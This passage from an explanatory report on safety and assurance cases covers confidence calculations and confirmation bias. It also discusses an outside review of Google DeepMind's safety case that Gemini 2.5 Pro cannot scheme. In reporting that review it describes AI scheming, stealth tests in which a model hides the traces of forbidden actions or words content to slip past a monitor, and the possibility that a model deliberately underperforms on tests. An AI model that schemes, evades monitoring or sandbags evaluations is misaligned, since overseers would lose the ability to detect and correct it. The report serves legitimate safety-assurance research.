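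A calculation can go wrong by giving a better figure when the case leaves out a whole kind of data. If the operator in the isolation case had forgotten about uploaded files, the case would have seven subclaims instead of eight, and the product would rise from 0.83 to 0.84.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such methods try to check whether the case is sound and calculate a probability at the same time. They would check soundness first and calculate a probability only if the case is sound. Forgetting uploaded files makes the side-claim "there are no other paths" false, so the case fails before anyone calculates a probability. This is a good answer if a reviewer notices the omission, but otherwise the inflated figure stands. As of 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tested their own method on Graydon and Holloway's examples. Designers of a newer method, which accounts for how much the subclaims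 depend on each other, report that it does not fail on those examples.

Large cases have the opposite problem. Suppose a claim rests on four supporting claims, each of those on four more, and so on for four levels, with 99 per cent confidence in each of the 256 items at the bottom. Multiplying those confidences gives only about 0.07 for the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that aircraft are much safer than such figures imply, partly because the calculation ignores backup systems and control software that corrects small errors within a few cycles. They use the figures mainly to compare parts of a case, and expect people to make the final decision by judging the case as a whole.

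*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found the same difficulty with AI. It applied both of Bloomfield and Rushby's calculations to a small part of a safety case for the claim that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent confidence in each. Few experts could honestly claim to be that sure about how future attackers will use a model. The required confidence might be lower if several different arguments supported the same claim, because the others could still support it if one failed.

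The paper also describes a trial in which language models, instead of a panel of experts, estimated the probabilities. Outsiders can reproduce these estimates more easily, but a panel of similar models could make the same mistake every time.

### Arguing that the system is unsafe

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Hobbs reports research showing that writing a safety case free of this confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has suggested that reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

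Engineers can use the same approach while writing the case. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company, which makes software for safety-critical systems, added eliminative argumentation to Goal Structuring Notation. Engineers record every doubt and argue that the system is unsafe, so their bias now helps to find problems. The company says this has completely changed how it uses the notation, but its account doesn't compare these cases with ones prepared the old way.

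Bloomfield and Rushby prefer an argument that a system is safe to one that it is "not unsafe", and use defeaters, or doubts about the argument, to guard against bias. The format may matter less than who supplies the doubts. An engineer with a deadline can list doubts that are easy to answer, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that people outside the company challenge the case. It also suggests ranking doubts by how likely they are to be right, how much they would damage the case and how much work they would take to resolve. For isolation, the doubt about support mode should rank near the top because it breaks the argument and takes minutes to confirm.

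### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming is when an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth matching that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which is the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

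Stephen Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which they released in April. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield was a member of the team. For each claim, they judged whether the test results were more to be expected if the claim was true than if it was false:

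| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational-awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

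The evidence is weakest for the claims that a decision to use the model would depend on. The tests are moderately good evidence of what the model did in them, but much weaker evidence of what it could do with the tools, memory and permissions it might have inside the company.

The number of tests also overstated the evidence. Nine of the 11 situational-awareness tasks were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise it could not finish a job without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. The invented service's 40 cases from five templates have the same weakness. All 11 tasks also took place mostly within a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over many sessions in a model with memory.

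Of the five stealth tasks, the reviewers found two especially informative. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and remove the traces. In the other, it had to word forbidden content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. The reviewers learned less from a long strategic task, because a model that was bad at planning would fail it however stealthy it was. Another task, in which the model tried to influence people's decisions, measured persuasion at least as much as stealth.

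The reviewers chose not to publish numerical weights because any probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and a more exact calculation would not have settled the main disagreements. Those were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". This is a fair criticism of confirmation measures, from a team that included one of their advocates, though the simple labels "moderate" and "weak" do seem to have been useful.

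The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had attached evidence to claims without an argument explaining the connection. For the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, the case cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees.

The reviewers offered counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither involved stealth. However, the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both events were also accidents, so they count more against the headline claim that the model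 "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" than against the text's narrower argument about scheming.

The list of doubts depends heavily on who writes it. Six outside reviewers listed 20 defeaters, including ten that they said Google DeepMind had already noted. One of those ten was the possibility that the model deliberately did badly on the tests. The company deserves credit for publishing doubts about its own case, and the reviewers praised its clear argument and its decision to release the tests. But it neither resolved those doubts nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable, which Assurance 2.0 requires.

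The case may also not stay valid for long. It depends on the AI model lacking situational awareness and planning ability, which developers are working to improve because they make models more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to include a description of the behaviour that would make it invalid. The operator of the invented service could do the same by stating that its isolation case expires when anyone adds a new path to customers' records.

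Google DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The strongest point in its favour, which the reviewers themselves raise, is that they could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. Open doubts are acceptable in a case published as research, but the reviewers' objection would still apply to anyone who cited this case as proof that the model was safe to use.

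The closest comparison known to the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case was the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. The team had little contact with Google DeepMind, so it spent time reconstructing information the company may already have had, such as a description of the whole system and an analysis of how harm could occur. With closer contact, it might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Its members, especially those with experience of AI and safety assurance, could see much of what the team found when they first read the case, so even a short expert review could be worthwhile.

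### Does the person deciding understand the case?

A safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming less true. Companies release systems under time pressure, and AI tools can now produce a coherent case that nobody involved really understands.

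Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever makes the decision should also write a small assurance case whose top claim is that they understand enough to make it. To support that claim, the decision-maker shows that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and says whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worked through the idea for a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent, but they have not yet tried the tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

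For the invented service, a reviewer could ask the manager who approves the isolation claim how many of the original 60 cases would fail if an engineer switched off the control. A manager who answers "all 60" has misunderstood the evidence, because at least 20 would still pass: the 12 that requested nonexistent data and the 8 that tested something else.
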